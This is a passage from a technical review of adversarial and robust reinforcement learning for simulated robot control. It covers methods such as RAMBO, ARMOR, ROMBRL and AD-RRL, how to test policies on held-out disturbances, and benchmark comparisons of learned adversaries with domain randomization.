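4. Update the model to lower the policy's return while still fitting the data, then go back to step 2.

Unlike the 2017 algorithm, RAMBO has no separate adversary network. Step 4 changes the model's parameters $\phi$ to minimize

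$$\lambda J(\pi,\hat P_\phi)-\mathbb E_{D}\big[\log\hat P_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

The second term is the usual fitting error. With $\lambda=0.0003$, it dominates wherever there are data. The gradient of the first term has the same form as a policy gradient, with the model in place of the policy:

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat P_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Big].$$

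Outcomes that are better than the critic expects become less likely, and worse ones become more likely.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that offline model-based methods can fail even with perfect dynamics, because their rollouts are short. When a state appears only at the end of rollouts, its value is used to update the previous step's value, but is never itself corrected because the policy never acts from that state. An overestimate there can spread to earlier states. RAMBO's adversary may also help with this problem, because it steers the model away from states with high estimated values, whether or not the estimates are right.

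### How much the adversary contributed

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots. Its scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d each have four datasets:

- "Random" comes from a random policy.
- "Medium" comes from a partly trained one.
- "Medium-replay" contains everything collected while training the medium policy.
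- "Medium-expert" mixes expert data with worse data.

RAMBO averaged 68.9 over the 12 datasets, and the next best method, MOReL, averaged 64.4. Without adversarial updates, RAMBO's average fell to 57.9. But the score of 68.9 uses the best of three settings for each dataset, and on four datasets the best setting was the one with $\lambda=0$, which switches the adversary off.

A fairer comparison keeps the rollout length at five steps throughout. The adversary then raises the average only from 57.0 to 61.7, and its effect depends heavily on the robot:

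| Dataset | With adversary | Without adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 92.8 | 47.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 93.5 | 36.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 76.8 | 86.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 62.1 | 85.0 |

The gains on Hopper are large, but the losses on Walker2d are less certain because each score averages five runs, and the score with the adversary in the last row has a standard deviation of 33.5.

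Choosing the best setting also required running the policies in the real environment, which offline training is supposed to avoid. Rigter and colleagues therefore tried choosing the setting from the critic's values alone, favoring low and stable ones. This gave an average of 65.5, barely above MOReL's.

RAMBO did poorly on tasks where a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. Its average score over six datasets was 11, compared with 63 for IQL, a method that uses no dynamics model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies may be too aggressive in these mazes and run into walls.

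### Improving on a reference policy

A max-min policy can be worse than the controller a company already uses. If the data don't cover that controller's actions, the adversary can make them look terrible. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with ARMOR, which compares the new policy with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the same model:

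$$\max_\pi\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal U_D}\big[J(\pi,\hat P)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat P)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal U_D$ contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. If $\mathcal U_D$ contains the true dynamics and the learner can represent the reference policy, the solution is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference on the real system. This is because copying the reference gives a difference of zero in every model, so the best worst-case difference is at least zero. Since the true dynamics are one of the models, the solution's difference on the real system is also at least zero.

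In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of five cells. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives 1. All the data come from a policy that goes left, while the reference policy goes right. Ordinary max-min training learns to go left, because the data don't rule out a model in which going right earns nothing. ARMOR instead considers the difference between the agent's return and the reference policy's. Going left could make this difference −0.9, because the right end may give 1 in a model that fits the data. Going right makes it zero in every model, so ARMOR copies the reference policy.

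ARMOR is not guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. If the reference is the best policy for one of the models in the set, the adversary can pick that model, and no policy can beat the reference there. For the same reason, running ARMOR again with its own result as the reference gives no further improvement.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the guarantee on 14 datasets, using a reference policy that imitated expert data from outside each dataset. ARMOR was clearly better than the reference on five. On the other nine, the confidence intervals overlapped, which is weak evidence that it was no worse. They note that the guarantee fails if training doesn't find a strong enough adversary.

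ARMOR can also run without an outside reference by first learning to imitate the dataset. On the nine non-random walking datasets, it averaged 87.6, compared with 83.7 for RAMBO and 88.0 for ATAC, a method that uses no dynamics model. ARMOR used a single dynamics network instead of an ensemble.

### Thin data and changed dynamics

An adversarial model can make the policy cautious where data are sparse or prepare it for dynamics that change after training. The D4RL evaluations of RAMBO and ARMOR test only the first aim, because the policies ran on the same simulated robots that had produced the data.

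Making a policy robust to errors in a learned model doesn't necessarily make it robust to later changes in the environment. Suppose an engineer collects enough data on a 1 kg cart that every model consistent with the data has a mass very close to 1 kg. The data reduce the need for caution about model error, but they also leave the adversary almost nothing to change, so the policy gets no preparation for a payload that later raises the cart's mass to 1.25 kg.

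*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one uncertainty set for both aims. Its theory requires the set to contain the dynamics that produced the data, so the set can shrink as the dataset grows. But in the experiments, the best size for the set depended on the strength of the test disturbance, which can't be determined from the dataset.

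The ROMBRL method makes the policy the leader in a Stackelberg game and the model the follower, as Huang and colleagues did with a learned adversary. RAMBO fixes the weight on fitting the data, but ROMBRL raises it when the model leaves the permitted set and lowers it otherwise. The policy's update accounts for how both the model and the weight will change in response. On one Walker2d dataset, accounting only for the model's response worked slightly better than alternating updates, while accounting for both worked much better.

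To test robustness, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the robot's motion. Its standard deviation was 5% of each change in the state. The scores are averages over the same nine datasets:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE (model-based) | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RORL (robust, no dynamics model) | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL (no dynamics model) | 80.4 | 77.5 |
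| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL has the highest score with noise, but the other methods' drops in score from adding noise are hard to interpret. Their scores without noise come from a public code library, so each drop may include differences between training runs. RAMBO's drop comes mostly from two Walker2d datasets, on which it scored 13.7 and 19.5 with noise. It still scored 80.9 on the third Walker2d dataset, which suggests that training may have failed on the other two. Each method also had only three runs per dataset.

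The noise is a mild test of changed dynamics because, like random pushes, it mostly cancels out over time. In a broader comparison that included lasting changes, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) found that robust methods helped less in offline than in online training.

ROMBRL also did well at controlling a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. Its average tracking error over three tasks was 47, compared with 68 for CQL and 168 for RAMBO. The simulator was a set of networks trained on data from a real tokamak.

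### Adversarial diffusion

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) tested changed dynamics more directly. In its online method, AD-RRL, the policy keeps collecting data in the nominal environment, and a learned model turns these data into harder practice episodes.

AD-RRL uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a whole trajectory remains. Predicting a trajectory all at once avoids the errors that build up when a model feeds each predicted state into its next prediction. A second network predicts the trajectory's return. At every denoising step, AD-RRL shifts the states slightly to lower the predicted return and adjusts the actions to match what the policy would do.

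The objective is CVaR at level $\varepsilon$. Its implied adversary reweights trajectories but can make none of them more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely. AD-RRL divides that limit among the $N$ denoising steps. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $N=100$, each step gets a factor of $10^{1/100}\approx1.023$. The size of the shift is

$$c_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N\,g_i^\top\Sigma_i g_i}},$$

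where $g_i$ is the gradient of the predicted return and $\Sigma_i$ the covariance of the noise at that step. The center of the distribution moves by $-c_i\Sigma_i g_i$. Foffano and colleagues claim that this keeps every trajectory within the limit. In fact, a step's factor equals 1.023 only at the new center and is larger for samples further along the same direction, so the method only approximates CVaR.

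The researchers trained each policy for 1.5 million steps, then changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. AD-RRL scored highest or close to it in most tests. The most informative baseline is PolyGRAD, which uses the same kind of diffusion model without the adversary. On Hopper, PolyGRAD did slightly better in the nominal environment (3347 versus 3280) but lost more when the physics changed, which supports the claim that the adversarial shift adds robustness. AD-RRL's returns also fell sharply under some extreme changes, perhaps because its practice episodes have to stay plausible under the nominal physics.

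The comparison with other robust methods is less convincing because the M2TD3 baseline probably hadn't learned the task. It scored 362 on the unaltered Hopper, whereas Tanabe and colleagues got nearly 3,000 with varied friction.

### Optimism when the learner can experiment

Offline methods have to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions because they can't try them. When an agent can interact with the environment, the same pessimism would keep it from learning whether those actions work. Curi and colleagues' method, RH-UCRL, is therefore optimistic when it chooses the protagonist and pessimistic when it chooses the adversary.

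Its model predicts the next state with a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ that shrinks as data accumulate. The plausible dynamics are

$$s'=\mu(s,a,d)+\beta\,\zeta(s,a,d)\,\sigma(s,a,d),\qquad -1\le\zeta\le1,$$

plus random noise. The number $\beta$ sets the width of the range, and $\zeta$ selects a point within it. The algorithm treats $\zeta$ as an extra control input that can push the prediction up or down. This keeps the two aims apart, since $\zeta$ covers what the learner doesn't yet know and the disturbance $d$ covers what may happen in use. Each episode has three steps:

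1. Choose the protagonist with the highest return against its worst adversary, under the most favorable plausible dynamics.
2. Choose the adversary that lowers this protagonist's return the most, under the least favorable plausible dynamics.
3. Run both on the real system and update the model.

Suppose a familiar maneuver has a worst-case return between 50 and 60, and an untried one has a worst-case return between 20 and 90. An offline max-min method compares the lower bounds, 50 and 20, and keeps the familiar maneuver. RH-UCRL compares the upper bounds, 60 and 90, and tries the new one. It keeps the new maneuver if the range narrows to 80 to 90, but goes back to the familiar one if it narrows to 30 to 40. After the last episode, RH-UCRL returns the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate, so optimism affects only what it tries during training.

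Curi and colleagues prove that, for a class of smooth dynamics, the average gap between the chosen policies' worst-case returns and the best possible worst-case return approaches zero. The proof assumes that the true dynamics stay within the plausible range and that the algorithm can solve the max-min problem for any given model, but neither is guaranteed with neural networks.

On a simulated pendulum, a baseline without optimistic exploration never learned to swing the pole up. A version with optimism but no adversary did, but its performance fell further than RH-UCRL's as the disturbances grew. The experiment tested robustness to a kind of disturbance that the designer had specified in advance. Training for such disturbances also requires applying them to the real system. For a car's brakes, an example from Curi and colleagues, that would include test stops on different road surfaces.

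## Testing on disturbances held out from training

People who call a policy robust usually expect it to cope with robots and disturbances it hasn't encountered before. Testing it on the training disturbances shows only that it learned to handle those. Testing for robustness requires held-out perturbations, whose size or kind was not used in training or in tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate or the adversary's force limit. A researcher who tries ten force limits and keeps the one that works best on heavy robots has used the heavy robots to build the policy, even if the policy never trained on one.

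A policy's score on a held-out perturbation means little without the scores of an ordinary policy and a policy trained directly on that perturbation. Suppose a robust policy scores 1,500 on a Hopper with a heavy torso. If an ordinary policy scores 1,450, the test is too easy to show much. If the ordinary policy scores 500 and a policy trained on the heavy Hopper scores 1,600, the robust policy has little left to gain. If the policy trained on the heavy Hopper scores 3,500 instead, the extra weight is still a serious problem for the robust policy.

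### Five grades of test

| Test | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary from training | The policy learned to resist this opponent | Whether other pushes of the same strength defeat it |
| A new adversary trained against the frozen policy | A dedicated search found no serious weakness | Whether a better search would find one |
| The same disturbance at a larger size | Performance doesn't collapse just beyond the training limit | Pushes at other places, and other causes of failure |
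| Another channel, such as mass after training on forces | The robustness isn't specific to pushes | Errors that act unlike any force used in training |
| Another kind of change, such as delay | The policy tolerates an error the adversary couldn't imitate | Other untested changes, and combinations |

A policy can pass the easiest test, against the adversaries it trained with, and still fail against a new one, as Curi and colleagues' RAP policy did. Testing with disturbances larger than those in training shows how quickly robustness fades. Nie and colleagues' Walker2d policy kept 25% of its undisturbed return at the attack strength used in training, but only 7% at twice that strength.

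A disturbance can enter through a new channel and still resemble those the policy met in training. For example, the extra mass of the 1.25 kg cart acts like an opposing force of at most 2 N, so it is no harsher than the forces a policy faces when trained against an adversary with a 5 N limit. Delay is a better test of unfamiliar errors, because an adversary strong enough to imitate it could make the task impossible. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues found that delay alone cut their strongest policies' scores on Hopper by about two-thirds.

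A policy that passes a test further down the table may still fail one above it. For example, a slow, cautious gait may tolerate a delay but still have a weak moment that a new adversary can exploit.

### Checking the attack

A badly trained new adversary makes the policy look more robust than it is. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used adversaries that slightly alter a robot's observations instead of pushing it. On policies for Ant and HalfCheetah, a strong earlier attack had cut the return to less than a tenth of its undisturbed value. The paper's learned adversary made the robots move backward, which produced a large negative return. It also did further damage to policies trained to resist such attacks.

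Even this kind of attack can miss a weakness. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) used it on a simulated walker trained with a robust method called WocaR. The walker had learned to keep its body low, and the attack didn't topple it or slow it down. They then also rewarded the adversary for exploring. They tried four exploration bonuses, including one for reaching a wide range of states and one for behaving differently from its earlier policies. The improved attack made the walker lean forward and fall, and across four tasks it reduced the performance of WocaR policies by 34% to 54%. A defense that stopped the attack with one bonus could fail against the attack with another.

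The same problem can affect a test with pushes, since the adversary again has to learn by trial and error. Three checks help to find out whether it has learned enough:

- **Training budget.** Suppose the protagonist's return is 2,800 after a million steps of attack training, 1,900 after 5 million and 1,850 after 20 million. The attack has nearly leveled off. If the return is still falling quickly, the attack needs more training.
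- **Seeds.** An attack can also level off because it is stuck. If one run in five finds the weakness, a single run misses it 80% of the time and ten runs all miss it 11% of the time. The lowest return matters most here, because averaging the ten runs hides the one that succeeded.
- **Other algorithms.** The policy should also face adversaries trained with another learning algorithm, adversaries trained against other policies, and simple pushes in a fixed direction. If any of these does more damage than the new adversary, the new adversary isn't the worst case.

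Raising the adversary's force limit is another quick check. The strongest possible adversary can't do less damage with a higher limit, so a clear rise in the protagonist's return is a sign that the adversary was poorly trained. The tester should also give the adversary all the information available. Zheng and colleagues hid the protagonist's training rewards from the adversary to imitate an outside attacker, but an engineer testing their own policy has no reason to do that.

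A policy retrained against one adversary has to be tested again against new ones. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes a policy fine-tuned against an adversary that had beaten it in a two-player game. A newly trained adversary still beat the policy, but by tripping its robot, whereas the first had won by confusing it. The fine-tuning had removed only one of the policy's weaknesses. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) reports that adversarial training almost halved the number of times attackers steered a policy to their chosen goals. But some policies didn't become robust, and new attackers could still exploit them.

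### Measures that disagree

The choice of measure can change which policy looks better on the same test results. In this invented example, two policies control robots whose torso mass ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 times the default.

| Mass relative to default | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Average | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 2,000 | 3,200 | 3,400 | 3,100 | 800 | 2,500 | 800 |
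| **Policy B** | 2,300 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2,400 | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,200 |

Policy A has the higher nominal return, 3,400 against 2,600, and the higher average return over the grid, but policy B has the higher return in its worst cell. The failure rate depends on the return threshold. If failure means a return below 1,000, A fails in one of the five cells and B in none. If it means a return below 3,000, A fails in two cells and B in all five.

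The average counts every cell equally, although the real robot may almost never be 40% too heavy. The lowest return in the grid doesn't depend on how the cells are weighted, but it is sensitive to noise. Suppose a policy's true return is the same in all 100 cells of a grid, and each measurement has a standard error of 100 points. The lowest measurement will then be about 250 points too low on average. Running new episodes in that cell and using only their returns removes this bias.

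Each cell usually contains an average over several training runs, which can hide failures. An average return of 2,200 could come from four runs that return 2,750 and one that returns zero. Averaging can also hide the worst case. Suppose one run scores zero on light robots and 3,000 on heavy ones, while another does the reverse. Both cells average 1,500, even though each policy has a worst case of zero. Since only one policy will control the robot, it makes more sense to find each run's worst case first and then report the average and spread of those values.

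### An early test of EPOpt and ordinary training

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the first broad comparisons on held-out physics. They used six simulated tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, with three versions of each:

- The default version kept all physical parameters fixed.
- The random version drew two or three parameters from ranges around the defaults.
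- The extreme version drew each parameter from just outside those ranges.

On Hopper, for example, the default friction coefficient was 0.8. It varied from 0.5 to 1.1 in the random version, and from 0.2 to 0.5 or from 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

The study measured the percentage of episodes in which the policy reached a goal, such as walking 20 meters. This goal stays the same when the torso is made heavier, whereas the return can change because the energy penalty changes. The default score comes from training and testing on the default version of the environment, and the interpolation score comes from training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score combines three tests on unfamiliar parameters. Two use policies trained on the default version, and the third uses policies trained on the random version and tested on the extreme version.

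The table shows the results for feedforward networks, averaged over the six tasks and five runs. A2C is a policy-gradient method with a critic.

| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalized better than the specialized ones. Their A2C results support this, since plain A2C did best at extrapolation and EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn. But EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO in every column. Part of that lead comes from the pendulum task, on which plain PPO scored 0% even without any variation. Without that task, EPOpt's lead over PPO falls from 11 percentage points to 2 for extrapolation and from 15 to 8 for interpolation.

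In the interpolation test, the "ordinary" algorithms trained on random parameters, so they were already using domain randomization. Policies trained only on the default version usually did much worse when the parameters changed. The study therefore supports varying the simulator during training and casts doubt on the extra benefit of EPOpt, but it didn't test a learned adversary.

Packer and colleagues tuned each method on the version it trained on, so the extreme version remained held out. They chose the ranges by hand to make policies trained on the default version struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one. This didn't work for MountainCar, in which a car has to climb a hill. PPO scored higher at extrapolation (90%) than at interpolation (84%), probably because the extreme version contained many light cars with strong engines, which made the task easier.

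Later tests have also given mixed results. Neither EPOpt nor domain randomization was clearly better in Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor test, and the ranking of domain randomization and adversarial populations depended on the robot. Results also still depend on the base algorithm, as they did for Dong and colleagues' herding method.

### Robust-Gymnasium

Most of these studies built their own tests, so their scores are hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a common set of more than 60 tasks, including walking, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents. Its software can disturb what the agent observes (including its reward), the actions it sends, and the environment itself, though not every task supports every type of disturbance.

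The disturbances come in four modes:

- Random disturbances add noise to a signal or a physical parameter.
- Adversarial disturbances come from an algorithm that tries to lower performance.
- Internal shifts change the robot, for example its torso length.
- External disturbances change its surroundings, such as the wind or the position of a table.

Each disturbance can act at every step, once per episode or at intervals, and users can combine them. The software supports two kinds of evaluation. Post-training tests introduce the disturbance only after training. In-training tests apply it during both training and testing, so they show whether a method can learn under a disturbance, but not how it handles one held out from training.

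Gu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to PPO's observations or actions on HalfCheetah. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the policy had trained without noise. They also used a large language model as an adversary that received the task, the current state and the reward, and supplied false observations. These false observations lowered PPO's performance on Ant more than uniform random noise from the same range did.

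The tests of robust algorithms used the in-training setting. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied on Ant, or when body lengths varied on Hopper. RSC, a method for handling misleading correlations, was more robust on two robot-arm tasks than two other methods, including ATLA, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues built for altered observations. The arm tasks changed two features together, such as an object's position and color, which suits RSC better than ATLA. These results show that current methods have clear limits, but they don't show how the methods would rank on unfamiliar disturbances.

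PCRPO, a method for tasks with safety limits, did better on Walker2d with noise in its actions or safety signal than without noise. A robust method's gain may therefore come partly from noise that helps training in general, so a fair comparison needs a baseline trained with random noise.

### Common faults

When a researcher tunes a method on the test grid, its best score partly reflects luck, and trying more settings increases that effect. Suppose every setting of two methods has a true return of 2,000, and measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 200. The best of 24 settings will score about 2,390 on average, and the best of six about 2,250. If the researcher reports these scores, the method with more settings will appear to lead by 140 points. Kamalaruban and colleagues' comparison had this same imbalance in the number of settings. Rerunning the chosen settings with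 new seeds removes this inflation, but the test conditions still aren't held out because they were used to choose the settings. Vinitsky and colleagues handled this better by choosing settings on one group of altered robots and testing on another.

Using few seeds can hide unreliable training. A method that fails in 20% of training runs has a 33% chance of showing no failure in five runs. In Packer and colleagues' results for EPOpt with PPO on the default Hopper, the success rate averaged 59% with a standard deviation of 48 points, roughly what three successful runs and two complete failures would give. Testing each policy for more episodes can't remove this variation, because it comes from training.

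Choosing the disturbance range after seeing the results can reverse a ranking. Suppose the two invented policies also run at 1.6 times the default mass, where A returns 300 and B returns 2,000. The averages become 2,133 for A and 2,333 for B, so B leads. A researcher can therefore favor A by stopping the grid at 1.4 or B by extending it to 1.6. Both ranges sound reasonable, so readers can't tell from the published table that the range was chosen after seeing the results. Setting the range from measurements of the real robot before training begins avoids this problem.

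A held-out test also becomes less informative as it is reused. Once someone changes a method because of a poor score, the test has become part of tuning. Researchers have tested on MuJoCo robots with altered mass and friction since at least 2016, and they are more likely to publish methods that do well on these tests. Published methods are therefore probably better suited to changes in mass and friction than to a delay or a worn joint.

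## Learned adversaries compared with domain randomization

Domain randomization is much simpler than adversarial training, because thousands of simulated robots can run in parallel without waiting for a second learner. An adversary is worth the added complexity only if it finds failures that random draws miss, or makes the protagonist practice failure cases more often.

### How often random draws find a failure

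Suppose a policy fails in 1% of the parameter range. The chance that 100 independent draws all miss the failures is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. With 300 draws it falls to 5%, and with 1,000 draws to less than 0.01%.

Most training runs have far more than 100 episodes. The table assumes 1,000-step episodes and gives the expected number that land in a failure region. The run sizes come from experiments described below.

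| Training run | Episodes | Failure in 1% of the range | Failure when 3 parameters are each in their worst tenth | Same with 5 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 million steps | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 147 million steps, 4,096 robots in parallel | 147,000 | 1,470 | 147 | 1.5 |

Random draws rarely miss a failure region that covers 1% of the sampling distribution, but they can easily miss one that depends on several parameters at once. Parallel simulation helps a lot when the failure depends on three parameters but very little when it depends on five. Even when the draws reach the 1% region, it makes up only 1% of the data, so a policy trained to maximize average return may still fail there.

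An adversary can raise the share of training episodes in which a given failure appears. Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes and half are used to update the adversary. If the failure appears in a tenth of the remaining 5,000, the protagonist trains on it 500 times, compared with 100 under uniform sampling.

But the adversary has to find the failure first. It can follow the slope if returns fall gradually toward the failure region. When returns are flat until the policy suddenly fails, an untrained adversary must find the region by chance, as domain randomization does. The adversary may also settle on a combination of parameters that no real robot has.

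*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) gives randomization some theoretical support. It studies controllers designed for a linear system estimated from $N$ samples. With a suitable sampling distribution, randomization reduces error at the best possible rate as $N$ grows. The paper also improves the known error bound for robust control, which prepares for the worst system consistent with the data, from order $1/\sqrt N$ to $1/N$. Randomization still has the better bound, and the paper conjectures that this is because robust control is conservative. Since these are upper bounds, the gap could also come from a weakness in the proof.

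### RRLS

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compared learned adversaries with domain randomization. All methods used TD3 as the base algorithm, with the same network sizes, and each was trained for 5 million steps with ten random seeds. Three physical parameters varied in each task. For Hopper, these were friction, torso mass and thigh mass.

The 2017 method's adversary changed these parameters during the episode instead of applying forces. The tests then used a grid of fixed parameter values. Each table cell gives the return for the worst combination, then the average over the grid.

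| Task | TD3, no variation | Domain randomization | 2017 method | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 20 / 7,501 | 960 / 4,651 | 2,323 / 5,577 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2,351 | 2,211 / 6,170 | −212 / 207 | 2,032 / 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1,688 | 170 / 276 | 274 / 1,193 |
| Humanoid standing up | 64,577 / 100,533 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 71,901 / 109,598 |
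| Walker2d | 114 / 2,965 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 360 / 2,493 | 2,214 / 4,311 |

Domain randomization has the highest average on all five tasks, as expected of a method that maximizes the average. It also has a better worst case than the 2017 method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The paper's text lists these three tasks as the ones where the 2017 method won, which contradicts its tables. The 2017 method has the better worst case on Ant and the humanoid. Given the spread between seeds, the gaps on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are probably real, while those on Hopper and the humanoid could be due to chance.

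M2TD3 performs better than domain randomization in the worst case on four tasks, though only its lead on Ant is large compared with the spread. So a learned adversary can beat randomization in the worst case, but the 2017 version usually didn't.

The Hopper result also shows how an extreme range can distort the worst case. The torso masses tested ran from 0.1 to 3, all below the standard 3.53, and the lightest torso had 3% of the standard mass. All four worst-case returns are far below the roughly 1,000 points a Hopper gets for standing still, so the differences between them have little practical meaning.

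The 2017 method was also at a disadvantage because its adversary could change the parameters at every step, while the tests kept them fixed. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, by Zouitine and colleagues, proposes a limit on parameter change that partly removes this disadvantage. On a scale where TD3's worst-case return is 0 and M2TD3's is 1, the limit raised the 2017 method's average score from 0.33 to 0.92, compared with 0.52 for domain randomization. Without the humanoid, whose scores vary most, the 2017 method's average rose from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.64 for domain randomization. The limit alone therefore moved the 2017 method from below domain randomization to above it on average, although on Ant it lowered the method's score from 0.44 to 0.14.

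The benchmark's other adversary blended its actions with the protagonist's, as in Tessler and colleagues' noisy model. Protagonists trained against it had a lower worst-case return than plain TD3 on every task. They were trained only with the default parameters, so their training never included the kind of change used in the tests.

### RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib* is much broader: Chen and colleagues implemented 17 robust methods and six ordinary ones for comparison. Eight of the robust methods, including RAMBO, learn from fixed datasets. Seven learn by interacting with the simulator: the 2017 method on PPO and on TRPO, domain randomization on SAC and on PPO, two versions of ATLA, and RSC. The other two, RAMU and SPiDR, must also respect safety limits.

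Most experiments used five training seeds per method, and each test condition was run for 20 episodes. Of the 273 test configurations, the main group of 220 changed one factor at a time in walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle tasks. Another 44 applied different kinds of disturbance to Hopper, and the remaining nine combined several changes. For the walking robots, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

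In the main group, the robust methods led the ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 points under the most severe. For the walking robots, the mildest changes altered gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe altered them by 40%. Both kinds of method scored lower as the changes grew.

These leads combine the effect of the robust methods with that of their base algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each method with its own base algorithm where they had a match:

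| Type of method | Lead over all ordinary methods | Lead over own base algorithm | Methods with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, varied environment | 9.6 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Offline, generative model | 9.8 | 2.5 | 3 |

The offline methods with a generative model have the largest lead over the ordinary methods, but about three-quarters of that lead disappears when they are compared with their own base algorithm. The top row covers both the 2017 method and domain randomization. Its matched figure of 6.6 averages one version of each, so we can't tell from it which is better.

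In the 44 tests on Hopper and its offline counterpart, SAC with domain randomization did best among the online methods when the dynamics changed and when motor commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, which trains PPO against altered observations, did best with disturbed observations and actions. Domain randomization's lead on delays is surprising because its training included no delays. SAC itself may partly explain the lead, since off-policy methods such as SAC generally scored higher than on-policy methods on the benchmark's walking tasks, though on-policy methods did better in one maze and in car racing.

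No two results in this benchmark differ only in whether training used an adversary or randomization. In the main comparison, randomization used SAC, while the 2017 method used PPO or TRPO. The benchmark tested the PPO version of randomization only on a humanoid robot and on an arm opening a drawer, and it did not test the 2017 method on either.

The training budgets differed too, with 1 million steps for the SAC methods, 2 million for most PPO and TRPO methods, and about 5 million for ATLA. Chen and colleagues say they gave PPO more steps than SAC because it needs more samples. On Walker2d, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, half as long as 1 million steps of SAC.

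The tests were also closer to the training conditions for randomization than to those for the 2017 method. For the walking robots, randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, and the main tests changed the same three parameters. The 2017 method trained with forces of up to 5 N on the feet, and also on the torso for HalfCheetah. Of the five dynamics tests on Hopper, three changed motor strength and only one used pushes. Still, most of the main tests went beyond the 10% range, so a high score on them required handling values outside the training range.

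### An adversary for a small aircraft

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) reports a more closely matched comparison. The simulated aircraft weighs 4.9 kg, has a wingspan of 2.1 m, and must follow looping paths with climbing and descending turns. The simulator adds sensor noise, control delays of up to 0.04 seconds, and a steady wind of 3 to 7 m/s with gusts.

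The adversary adds errors to six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments. Limits from flight data restrict the size of each error and how much it can change per step. The comparison policies trained with random errors under the same two limits, and both groups of policies used PPO.

Marquis and colleagues trained four policies for each combination of method and training length, and flew each policy 1,000 times. The test errors came from an adversary trained against a separate, model-based controller, so neither group of policies had trained against it. Each cell below averages four policies, and control effort measures how far the commands depart from the planned ones.

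| Training | Mean path error (m) | Maximum path error (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 100 iterations | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
| Random errors, 500 iterations | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
| Adversary, 100 iterations | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversary, 500 iterations | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

After 100 iterations, the adversary had made the policies worse. After 500, it had reduced their mean error by 15% and their maximum error by 27% compared with training on random errors. All four adversarially trained policies then had a lower maximum error than any of the four trained with random errors. If the method made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 70.

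Updating the adversary takes separate flights, so adversarial training used more simulation than random training for the same number of iterations. The extra simulation probably doesn't explain adversarial training's lead. Random training did not improve path following between 100 and 500 iterations, so more of it seems unlikely to close the gap.

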